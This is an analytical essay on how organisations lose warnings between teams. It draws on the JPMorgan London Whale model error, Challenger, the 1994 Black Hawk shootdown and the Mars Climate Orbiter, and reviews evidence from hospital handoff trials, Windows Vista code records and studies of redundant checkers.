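This was an unassigned check, because bank policy did not specifically require anyone to test the spreadsheets. SR 11-7, already in force, named the check but did not assign it to a team. The first row is open to dispute, because anyone who runs a model presumably has some duty to run it correctly. If that duty were enough to assign the check, the error would be a missed signal. But the duty is too general, and it would have left Hagan checking his own formula with the same assumptions that had let the mistake through.

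The error may also have entered the spreadsheet after the model's approval on 30 January. The task force found that staff frequently changed formulas and code, and that the model contained a component the reviewers had never approved.

Approving the use of manual spreadsheets was a bad decision rather than a blind spot, because the reviewers saw the problem and could have withheld approval. They called the process "error prone" but approved it anyway, relying on a plan to automate it. The task force concluded that the reviewers had no basis for believing the unit could do this in time.

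The unit never automated the process, and neither the Model Review Group nor the unit's risk managers checked whether it had. Either could have found out with a phone call, so neither lacked the access or skill to check. The plan made the unit responsible for the work but gave nobody the job of confirming that it was finished, so this was another unassigned check. Arguably, reviewers who impose a condition take on a duty to check it, in which case they missed a signal. Either way, the plan should have listed a name and a date for each item.

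The task force also found that the unit's risk managers saw themselves as "consumers" of the model rather than as partly responsible for developing and operating it. Peter Weiland, the unit's head of market risk, told the Senate subcommittee that he described the portfolio's risks but did not challenge trading decisions. The bank evidently thought, at least afterwards, that these managers shared responsibility for the model. But they did not know they had this duty, so it was too vague to count, and their passivity helps explain why nobody was positioned to catch the formula error.

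The bank missed a warning sign when the unit's VaR suddenly halved. Normally it would have run the old and new models side by side for several months and looked into any differences. The Model Review Group did not compare their results because it assumed a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. The group was responsible for reviewing the model, could have obtained both sets of figures and had the skill to question the drop.

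Hagan could also have raised the alarm. He had written that his method would tend to produce a higher VaR, but he later recalled that its VaR was generally about 20% lower than the old model's. When the investigators told him that the VaR had fallen by half on the first day, he mouthed "wow" and said he hadn't known. Yet Martin-Artajo had forwarded him an email containing the forecast of a 44% cut on 23 January, so his surprise is a little hard to believe.

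Reviewers approved a model that halved the risk reading, and managers kept the limit at $95 million, which then permitted as much risk as a $190 million limit had under the old model. It took both decisions to let the traders take so much more risk. Staff had seen the connection and recommended a $70 million limit, so this was a known problem that managers put off. Even the lower limit might have achieved little, since the new model's reading of $68 million on 6 April would still have been within it.

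### The case that the bank had too little independence

Most of these facts also support a different reading, that the trouble came from separating the roles too little. Hagan worked for the man who wanted a lower VaR. He then ran the model himself, so no second person had to understand the spreadsheets to use them. Keith Stephan, the unit's market risk officer in London, should have been a check on both men, but he was named as co-author of the new method. During the January breach he recommended pressing for its approval so that it could be used the following week.

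The traders' side also pressured the validators. When Martin-Artajo forwarded the email about the 44% cut, he told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have become more willing to overlook operational flaws. On 27 January, bank staff agreed by email that if the January tests looked all right, they would start using the model before the review was complete.

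Managers also saw many warnings unrelated to the new model. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and advisories between January and April, across five measures. One measure, the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in the market price of credit risk, exceeded its limit by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014), managers heeded only one limit, on the loss expected if credit spreads widened by a tenth, and its breach led Drew to halt trading in March.

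A separate calculation estimated that the portfolio, as it stood in late February, could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year. Weiland told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage", and later said he meant they were unreliable. The eventual loss was close to $6.3 billion. The match was partly luck, because the calculation described an extreme scenario and was not a forecast, but it gave the right order of magnitude while the traders were still adding to the portfolio.

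This reading explains more of the episode than the blind spot does, including the rushed approval, the conditions without dates and the lack of interest in why VaR had halved. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank's own first detailed account, lists poor judgement, execution and escalation in the unit first.

But more independence would not by itself have exposed the formula error. A Model Review Group free from pressure could have followed bank policy without ever opening the live spreadsheets. The OCC, the unit's main regulator, was independent of everyone involved, yet it received the breach reports and notice of the new model and asked no questions about either at the time. Requiring the reviewers to test the live model might also have achieved little without more independence. They had already found one serious weakness and let it through, and might have done the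 same with a second.

The case also counts against blaming the error on handoffs in general. Hagan both built and ran the model, so no knowledge could get lost in a handoff between builder and deployer, yet the mistake survived for months. The gap was between the validators, whose required work ended with approval, and the unit that used the model every day, so combining the builder's and deployer's jobs did not close it.

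### How much of the loss did the error cause?

The error could have added to the losses only by keeping the unit's VaR below its limit, and it may well have done that. The new model's first reading was $66 million. If the formula error accounts for the whole difference between the two models, a corrected version would have given about $132 million. If a corrected version would have been 20% below the old model, in line with Hagan's recollection, it would have given about $106 million. Both figures are above the unit's normal limit of $95 million. The first is also well above the temporary limit, and the second is slightly above it.

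These estimates are rough because Hagan may have been remembering results from the faulty spreadsheets, and the model had other calculation errors. Campbell (2016), in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, writes that the formula led to a significant understatement of risk. The bank's task force concluded only that the formula "likely" halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, and gave no dollar figure for the effect.

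It is less clear that a continuing breach would have stopped the traders. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the traders could not have tripled the portfolio without the new model, and that enforcing the old limit in January would have reduced the losses and perhaps prevented them. That assumes managers would have enforced the limit, but they raised it when the breach occurred and went on to tolerate hundreds of breaches of other limits.

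The size of JPMorgan's positions mattered more than how their risk was measured. *A whale in shallow waters* (Valérian, 2017) attributes the disaster mainly to a strategy far too big for its market. Four US banks held 90% of that market, and JPMorgan was the largest of them. When it tried to change course, it had to trade with rivals who could see its predicament and had no reason to offer good prices. A VaR model based on ordinary daily price movements can't measure that danger well, even if every formula is correct. Limits on the size of individual positions would have addressed it directly. JPMorgan's investment bank had such limits for the same instruments, but the Chief Investment Office had none.

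Some of the loss was probably unavoidable before anyone used the new model. In late December 2011 the traders estimated that closing 35% of the portfolio could cost as much as $516 million. At that rate, closing all of it would have cost about $1.5 billion, and probably more, because each sale would have moved prices further against the bank. That leaves up to $4.7 billion of the loss that the portfolio's growth in 2012 might explain. The formula error could have caused much of that if a continuing VaR breach would have forced the traders to stop, but almost none of it if managers would have raised the limit again. The managers' behaviour in January makes a smaller share more likely.

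## How organisations lose warnings between units: findings from accident research

JPMorgan's spreadsheet error went uncorrected for months, although several people could have found it with little effort. Sociologists and psychologists have studied similar failures in mines, railways, aircraft and spacecraft since the 1970s. They tend to agree that most disasters come with warnings, but disagree about why the warnings get lost and therefore about what an organisation should change.

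### Warnings that nobody puts together

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner compared the public inquiries into three disasters: the slide of a colliery waste tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, a collision on a level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, and a fire at a leisure centre on the Isle of Man. The disasters shared features such as rigid institutional beliefs, attention to the wrong hazard and neglect of complaints from outsiders.

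Turner later called the period before a disaster its incubation. An organisation starts with beliefs about its hazards and with precautions that most people accept as adequate. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate. Some go unnoticed, and people notice others but each have only part of the information and interpret it in their own way. Sharing everything would take too long, so each group passes on only what it thinks the others need.

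At Hixon in January 1968, an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over a newly automated crossing, killing 11 people. The transporter was moving at about two miles an hour and needed about a minute to clear the track, while a train could arrive 24 seconds after the warning lights began to flash. Railway engineers knew about the 24 seconds and the haulage crew knew how slowly the load moved, but recognising the danger required both facts. The railway expected drivers of slow loads to telephone the signalman before crossing, but neither the crew nor their police escort did so.

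If Turner is right, investigators should usually find the pieces of a warning in several units' files, and each piece should have seemed minor to the people who held it. Adding observers would then achieve little unless somebody also had the job of combining what they saw.

Hindsight makes this pattern too easy to find. After a collision, anyone can see which two facts belonged together, but beforehand the railway and the haulier each had thousands of facts. Turner also studied only disasters, so his cases can't show how often scattered information does no harm. ccrm90, whose essay *Disaster Incubation* discusses Turner's idea, conceded to a reader that any point an investigator picks as the start of an incubation is somewhat arbitrary.

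### What each level of review receives

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* explains that the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her 1996 book of the same name, rejected the familiar account that managers under pressure to launch knowingly overrode their engineers. She had spent years studying NASA's documents and the investigators' interviews.

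Her explanation has two main parts. The first is the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gets used to departing from its own standards because nothing terrible follows. Hond (2025) reports in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that engineers added putty to protect the joints, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

The second part, structural secrecy, explains why nobody outside the group corrected it. Specialists can't fully follow one another's work, reports get shorter as they move up, and safety staff depend on information from the people they check. Vaughan claims that knowledge would be lost this way even if everyone were entirely open. She would expect doubts to shrink as reports move up, so that senior officials receive a firm conclusion without the arguments behind it. Her claim is more worrying than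 the account in PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), which describes a tendency towards secrecy within silos and so makes it sound as though people were hiding things.

The engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had seen damage to the rings as early as 1981. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found that soot had passed the first ring in two joints. They then squeezed rings in the laboratory and released them to see how fast the rubber sprang back. At 100°F (38°C) the ring never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had still not recovered after ten minutes, although a joint has to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition.

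Thiokol reported to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Marshall reported to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center, and they reported to headquarters. The presidential commission that investigated the accident traced what each level received:

- **Marshall** received the flight damage reports and the laboratory results. In July 1985 it imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until somebody resolves or waives the problem, and then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's.
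- **Johnson's programme managers** did not know about the constraint or the waivers, according to the commission.
- **Headquarters** received a single chart on the January 1985 damage at its launch review, and the chart called the risk acceptable. The official who gave final approval for Challenger did not know about the waivers either.

Structural secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because headquarters staff heard a detailed briefing on the damage in August 1985. Some senior people knew enough to ask for more.

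On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. Marshall's managers attacked the evidence. After half an hour of private discussion, Thiokol's own managers withdrew the recommendation. Marshall did not tell the senior managers at Johnson or headquarters about the argument. Vaughan interprets this as NASA's usual practice, since the contractor no longer objected.

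Those senior managers had the authority to stop the Challenger launch. They had to decide whether the shuttle was ready, and their staff had the skill to question the boosters, but they had no access to the dispute. The engineers' warning was overruled, and the division between levels kept it from reaching the senior managers.

Thiokol and Marshall had better data than they used that night, although Hond writes that the engineers didn't have enough to persuade the managers. Their discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, one of which had taken place at 75°F, so the damage seemed unrelated to cold. The commission later included the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all fall among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626,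 or about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after the accident, but the pattern was in the data. Thiokol and Marshall missed that signal, and a better route to headquarters would not have fixed this.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. Marshall's managers could pressure a contractor that depended on them for business. Perrow's account explains the reversal on the last night better than Vaughan's does, but it explains less well why the people with the most power never heard about the argument. In the later edition of her book, Vaughan saw a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

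### When practice moves away from the rules

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying officials through a no-fly zone that the fighters were patrolling. An AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both the fighters and the helicopters.

Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the accident to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for an operation in which every unit may depend on every other. On most days the units barely interact, and crews find some of the rules a nuisance, so each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and the adapted version becomes normal, but each unit assumes that the others still follow the written one. In Snook's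 theory, a long safe period ends on the first day when two units actually depend on each other. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that the rules still work. Before the accident, the operation in Iraq had flown more than 50,000 hours over 1,000 days without a major accident.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, reports that Black Hawk crews routinely kept their outside electronic identification code inside the zone, although aircraft were supposed to switch to a different one on entering. Nobody had told the crews this was wrong. The daily flight orders gave times for other aircraft but only the words "as required" for the helicopters.

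The rules also barred aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the helicopters had an official exemption because they flew so often to a town just inside the border, but the fighter pilots hadn't heard of it. The AWACS controller for routes into the zone didn't normally hand the helicopters over to the controller for the zone itself. That saved effort while the helicopters stayed near the border, but on 14 April they flew deep into the zone.

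The F-15 pilots reported unknown radar contacts twice. The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks had entered the zone, and their equipment was receiving friendly signals from the helicopters for several minutes before the shooting, but nobody told the pilots. Each pilot made one pass, looked for two to four seconds and took the helicopters to be Iraqi, or at least did not say otherwise. The helicopters' wrong code may not have mattered. GAO cites an Air Force analysis which found that, on some of the settings the pilots described, they should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters used, and nobody has established why they did not.

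Snook blamed the missing handoff partly on a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues reply that the controllers didn't normally hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. That suggests habit rather than bad luck, which supports Snook's broader theory that practice drifts away from written rules. But Leveson and colleagues also found that nobody had ever written a procedure for controlling helicopters inside the zone, so some of what looks like drift was crews improvising where no rule existed. The remedy in those cases is to write the missing rule, rather than to compare an existing rule with what people do, as one would for drift.

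The AWACS crew could have prevented the shooting that morning. Its job included warning fighters about other aircraft, and it had the training to read the signals on its screens, but it missed those signals and gave no warning. Crew members later disagreed about who should have been tracking what. Air Force regulations made the surveillance officers responsible for unidentified aircraft throughout the zone, but those officers believed their area stopped at the zone's southern edge.

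The operations staff of the air component were best placed to notice the months of drift, since their headquarters wrote the airspace rules and briefed new crews on them. They had the duty and the skill to notice it but lacked information about what the helicopters were doing. The army's weekly schedules left out details that the air staff needed, and the army had no channel for sending them its daily reports. No one from the helicopter unit had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. After the mission changed in 1991, commanders had abolished the post that linked the two headquarters without replacing it. In a bank, the equivalent of this drift would be a change made to a model after approval without a change request.

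The commander of the whole task force had the duty and skill to oversee the operation and direct access to two parts of it, but he still misunderstood the third. He flew as a passenger on the helicopters, where the radar coverage seemed good. He also flew F-16 fighters and saw the helicopters' schedules in that squadron's orders, so he assumed that every squadron had them. The head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get them, but the F-15 squadron had not.

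### Faults that wait for a trigger

The psychologist James Reason separated active failures, the slips and mistakes of people at the controls, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures leave in a system long before an accident. He compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes for their weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) shows that Reason developed this model over about ten years, with direct help from John Wreathall. Reason's *Human error* (2000) recommends studying the conditions in which people work and building defences against their errors, instead of blaming individuals for forgetfulness or inattention.

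Latent conditions matter most when one weakens several defences at once, because separate teams then miss the same faults, much as a builder reviewing its own model misses the faults it missed while building it. If three checks each miss 10% of faults independently, 0.1% of faults get past all three. If an outdated document that all three teams use also disables every check in 5% of cases, about 5.1% get through. Reason's model implies that an organisation can find such weaknesses before an accident, because they already exist. It gives no guidance on where to look, which is a limitation because an investigator who searches after a disaster will find weaknesses in almost any organisation.

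Mars Climate Orbiter shows how a latent fault can sit in the connection between two teams. NASA lost contact with the spacecraft on 23 September 1999 while it was firing its engine to enter orbit around Mars. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission and navigated, while Lockheed Martin, which had built the spacecraft, operated it from Denver. The spacecraft often fired small thrusters during the flight, and software on the ground calculated the push from each firing and wrote it to a file for JPL's navigators. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the software produced these figures in pound-seconds, although the specification required newton-seconds.

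A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software counted each push at less than a quarter of its true size. If one firing gave the 629-kilogram spacecraft a push of one pound-second, its speed would change by about 7.1 millimetres a second, but the navigators would have recorded 1.6. Left uncorrected for 100 days, that error of 5.5 millimetres a second would put the spacecraft about 47 kilometres from its calculated position, ignoring gravity.

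A second failure of communication made the first one worse. The spacecraft's lopsided solar panel caught the sunlight unevenly. Engineers had dropped a plan to cancel the effect by turning the spacecraft over every day, but nobody told the navigators. The thrusters therefore fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. With the right units, the extra firings would have done little harm.

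The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had aimed for it to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. In the final week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before the engine burn it was as low as 110. Calculations after the loss put the actual altitude at 57 kilometres, below the 80-kilometre minimum the spacecraft could survive.

The navigators had noticed a problem in April, within about a week of starting to use the files. It was hard to diagnose because tracking from Earth measures speed only along the line of sight, and most of the push was at right angles to that line. They pursued it by email instead of filing a formal report. Four days after the loss they consulted the spacecraft engineers, and two days later the cause was clear. For five months the two groups had held, between them, the information needed to find it, as Turner would have predicted.

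JPL's navigators could have caught the error in time. They were responsible for resolving the discrepancy but did not have enough access or skill. The spacecraft had been calculating the same pushes in the correct units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. They had joined from outside the development team shortly before launch and had taken no part in the design reviews or the tests of the ground software. They also assumed that the spacecraft closely resembled an earlier one they knew.

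NASA's investigators also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end against its specification. A mission assurance manager could have made sure the file met the specification, but the operations project had no such manager. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, blamed the loss on the agency's checks rather than on the mistake itself.

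Splitting development from operations clearly did damage here, because almost none of the people who understood the spacecraft moved to operations with it. Understaffing also did damage, as one group was running three missions and the orbiter had only one dedicated navigator besides the team's leader. NASA's investigators wanted navigators at the design reviews, engineers working alongside them, and independent experts checking the navigation. They did not recommend merging everyone into one team.

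### Can any structure prevent these accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will eventually fail however well people organise them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, so one failure spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds new interactions. People on the spot need to use their judgement to handle unforeseen interactions, but tight coupling requires central control and strict obedience to procedure. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both.

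NASA's next loss, Mars Polar Lander, is close to what Perrow had in mind. It disappeared on 3 December 1999, less than a month after the orbiter report. The most probable explanation is that the jolt of its legs unfolding, high above the ground, triggered the sensors meant to detect landing. The software stored that signal and shut off the engines when it began checking for touchdown at about 40 metres. The legs, sensors and software each worked roughly as intended, but their combined effect was a failure, and nobody on Earth could intervene once the descent began. Even so, a test of the unfolding legs with working sensors and the real software would probably have exposed the problem.

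The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few serious accidents. They found that crews on US aircraft carriers switched between the two styles Perrow thought incompatible. Routine work followed the hierarchy, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most made the decisions, and junior sailors could halt a landing if they saw a hazard. Several people watched and listened to each operation. Reason adds that such high-reliability organisations are constantly preoccupied with possible failure.

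Turner chose to study disasters and the Berkeley group chose successes, so neither could compare organisations that differed only in structure. Aircraft carriers also have advantages that are hard to copy. Their crews are large and train constantly, and they can see much of the danger on one deck, whereas a bank's validators can't see that a data feed has changed by looking around the room.

Perrow and the Berkeley group are closer than they first appear, since neither claimed that accidents must be frequent or that careful organisations could rule them out. They disagree about how much good organisation can achieve, which depends on the system. The orbiter's navigators had five months to compare notes, which is very loose coupling, so Perrow's argument does little to excuse that failure. It is still a good reason not to expect any arrangement of teams to catch every combined effect.

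### Why finding someone to blame is a different task

An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 mistakes in the Black Hawk shootdown. When many officials contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it, a difficulty the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Blaming whoever is at the top punishes people for things they could not have known, while blaming everyone leaves no particular person accountable. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as reasonable ignorance or compulsion.

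People in divided organisations often have good reasons for not knowing about a problem. When the organisation's structure keeps a fact from everyone who needed it, which is called structural secrecy, each of them may have an honest excuse for a failure that happened anyway. People assigning blame already know the outcome and can trace it back to the acts that led to it, but people trying to prevent a failure have to notice one faint discrepancy among many harmless ones. An organisation can therefore decide who was at fault without making the next failure easier to see, or fix the cause without deciding who was at fault.

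After the shootdown, the Air Force changed its procedures and disciplined officers in separate processes. Commanders began to change procedures within 24 hours. They put helicopter flight times in the daily orders, fitted radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on the rotor blades. These changes did not depend on finding out who was at fault. The disciplinary process examined 14 officers and took far longer. A court-martial acquitted the only officer it tried, and most of the others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling.

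The search for culprits also made it harder to find out what happened. A safety investigation had begun on the day of the shootdown, under rules that promise witnesses confidentiality because they may be the only source of some facts. The Defense Secretary ordered a more public inquiry, and the confidential one stopped. Leveson and colleagues write that the threat of court-martial made it impossible to establish exactly why the controllers disagreed about their duties. The pilots' accounts changed significantly between the first day and their testimony a week later.

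Still, assigning responsibility for a check in advance can help, because people who expect to answer for it have a reason to do it. Thompson later proposed making particular officials responsible for finding flaws in an organisation's design. When NASA's investigators asked who was in charge of Mars Polar Lander, staff hesitated, and the investigators recommended naming one mission manager. They also reported that, since the loss of the orbiter, members of the lander's team had become defensive with one another and were failing to raise their concerns.

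## What studies measure about handoffs and duplicate checks

In the JPMorgan, northern Iraq and Mars cases, someone had information that another team needed. These cases explain how a handoff can fail but, like the disasters Turner studied, they can't show how often handoffs cause harm.

A study that looks only at failed projects can't show whether projects fail more often when messages get lost between teams. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects fail, and the study finds that an important message got lost in 9 of those 10. If messages also got lost in 99 of the 990 successful projects, the failure rate is about 8% among projects that lost a message (9 of 108) and 0.1% among the rest (1 of 892). But if messages got lost in 891 of the successful projects, the failure rate is 1% in both groups.

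Widely quoted statistics have the same weakness. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, that communication errors contributed to about two-thirds of the most serious adverse events. Nobody knows how many uneventful days on the same wards included a communication error.

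Hindsight also distorts the picture, as it did at Hixon. JPMorgan's halved risk reading now looks like an obvious warning, but other new models have presumably lowered a bank's risk reading for good reasons, and the Senate did not investigate those. To correct for both problems, researchers need to count handoffs that went well, or compare teams that hand work over differently. Hospitals are a good place to do this because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift.

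### Better handoffs in hospitals

The best-known handoff programme is I-PASS, which gives doctors a fixed order for handing over a patient: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a test of the I-PASS handoff programme on children's wards at nine hospitals in the US and Canada. The researchers measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then measured for another six months at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm that doctors could not have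 prevented hardly changed, though it would probably have fallen too if the patients had been healthier overall. Handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the change.

The study had no control group, so anything else that improved at these hospitals over the same period could have contributed to the drop in errors. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, although the doctors who classified each incident did not. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital, errors fell from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would have been about 17%.

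The types of error that fell are also a bit puzzling. Diagnostic errors dropped by about a third, as one might expect if incoming doctors understood their patients better, but medication errors, about half the total, did not change significantly. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, which looks at least partly like a change in how staff recorded errors.

A larger study followed in 32 hospitals, covering adult patients as well as children. Starmer and colleagues found that harm from poor handoffs fell by 47%. The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. However, the harm figures came from surveys of the trainee doctors, who had been through the programme's training. The study again had no control group, and the organisers chose the hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for their institutional support.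 Six authors hold equity in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, though they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no ties to it.

A randomised trial tested I-PASS in six Argentine children's intensive care units. All the units began with their usual handoffs and switched to I-PASS at different times, in random order. Handoffs again became more complete, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but a 30% reduction like the one in the nine-hospital study looks unlikely in these units.

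In a trial across eight adult intensive care units, staff felt badly prepared after 7.2% of handoffs under I-PASS, down from 10.2%, but patients did not leave intensive care any sooner. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that improvements in written handoffs lasted for 18 months, with no significant change in readmissions.

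One explanation is that intensive care staff watch their patients so closely that they soon discover whatever the handoff left out. If so, a poor handoff does the most harm where the receiving team has few other ways to learn the facts. Studies with weaker designs may also have overstated the benefit. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the existing trials are too small to distinguish between them.

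### Who wrote the faulty parts of Windows Vista?

Software companies record every change to their code, so researchers can compare thousands of components from one organisation. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) used such records to study Windows Vista, the version of Microsoft's operating system released in 2007. Vista contained 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up a program, built from more than 50 million lines of code.

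The researchers calculated eight measures of who had worked on each file. Some were counts, such as how many engineers had edited the file and how many of those had since left the company. Others measured how widely the work was spread across the hierarchy. Suppose three divisions made 200, 40 and 10 of the 250 edits to a file. Two of them each made more than 10% of the edits, so the file scores 2 for the number of divisions involved. They expected files with higher scores to fail more often.

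They then used the measures to predict which files would be prone to failure in the first six months after release, and compared these predictions with those from more familiar measures.

| Basis of the prediction | Flagged files that were failure-prone | Failure-prone files that were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational measures | 86% | 84% |
| Amount of change to the code | 79% | 80% |
| Complexity of the code | 79% | 66% |
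| Links to other files | 74% | 70% |
| Share of the code that tests had run | 84% | 54% |
| Bugs found before release | 74% | 63% |

The comparison with bugs is the most relevant to oversight. A manager who relied on pre-release bug counts would have missed 37 of every 100 failure-prone files. Knowing who had worked on the files would have cut that to 16. The organisation chart therefore provided information about risk beyond the testers' bug counts.

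This doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the failures. A difficult file needs more edits, involves more engineers from more divisions, and is more likely to fail. One of the eight organisational measures was the number of edits, which was also one of the measures of code change. All eight contributed to the prediction, so the result can't be credited to divided ownership alone. A more convincing test would compare files of the same size, difficulty and number of edits that differed only in how many divisions had shared the work.

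The records also show that code often passed to new people. On average, 31 engineers worked on each file carried over from an earlier version of Windows, and only two of them had worked on that file for the previous release, Windows Server 2003. The newcomers had to learn much of the reasoning behind the code from documents, managers or colleagues.

### Data scientists and software engineers

Research on machine-learning teams is closer to the subject but measures less. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. The problems they described arose where data scientists and engineers had to agree on requirements, exchange data or fit a model into a product. Most concerned communication, documentation, engineering or process.

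The sample was 45 people from 28 organisations, so at least 11 organisations supplied only one interviewee, and the researchers heard just one side of those handoffs. They were also looking for difficulties, and people asked about difficulties will usually think of some. Interviews like these can identify what gets lost between teams, but not how often it happens or whether the product suffers.

*On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) looks more closely at one project. Participants were positive about communication between the two teams, yet one software engineer could not judge whether the data the team had requested was sufficient for the model or in the expected format. That engineer could see the data but lacked the skill to recognise a fault in it, like the lending staff in the invented weekly-feed example. Requirements kept changing and news of the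 changes spread slowly, so the documents were hard to keep up to date. An engineer who joined midway received no formal documentation and learned how the system worked by asking colleagues.

Surveys can miss gaps in a team's communication because people can't report that they lack information they have never heard of. A team can therefore be happy with its communication and still lack a fact it needs.

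*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documenting both the whole system and each part in terms that every role understands. It also recommends a named owner to approve the documents and a record of changes, and suggests that machine-learning scientists write for the other roles as well as for one another. This advice is sensible and would have helped the engineer who joined midway, but nobody has tested it the way hospitals tested I-PASS.

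### When a second checker makes things worse

Having more people check the result may not be a reliable remedy when information gets lost between teams. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned against relying on extra people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in 2004, when US officials were adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He argued that extra guards could make a site less secure. A single cause can defeat all the guards at once, each guard may make less effort, assuming the others will cope, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

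People usually justify a second checker by assuming that the two checkers' misses are unrelated, as in the earlier example of a builder and an equally good reviewer. If each misses a share *p* of faults and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). Their misses are unrelated when *r* is 0 and identical when *r* is 1.

| Arrangement | Each checker misses | Correlation | Faults that get through |
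|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | – | 10% |
| Two independent checkers | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| Two checkers with similar habits | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Two independent checkers who relax | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Two checkers with similar habits who relax | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |

Suppose a careful checker misses 10% of faults. Adding a second careful checker helps half as much if their misses have a correlation of 0.5 than if they are independent. Correlation alone can't make two checkers worse than one, because at worst they both miss the same 10%. A little laziness alone doesn't either, since two independent checkers would each have to miss about 32% of faults before they did worse together than one careful checker. But when laziness is combined with a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse once each misses more than about 17%.

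When builders take more risks, they hand over more faults, but the checkers still catch the same share. Suppose a builder with one checker normally hands over 100 faults, of which 10 get through. A second checker with similar habits would reduce that to 5.5. If the builder relies on the extra check, tests less and hands over 200 faults, 11 get through, one more than with a single checker, while everyone involved still believes the system has become safer.

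Adding people can also add risks, which the table leaves out. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly working for thieves, a site with 50 guards has nearly a 5% chance of employing at least one who does. Similarly, an extra reviewer with permission to edit a model could introduce a fault, usually by accident.

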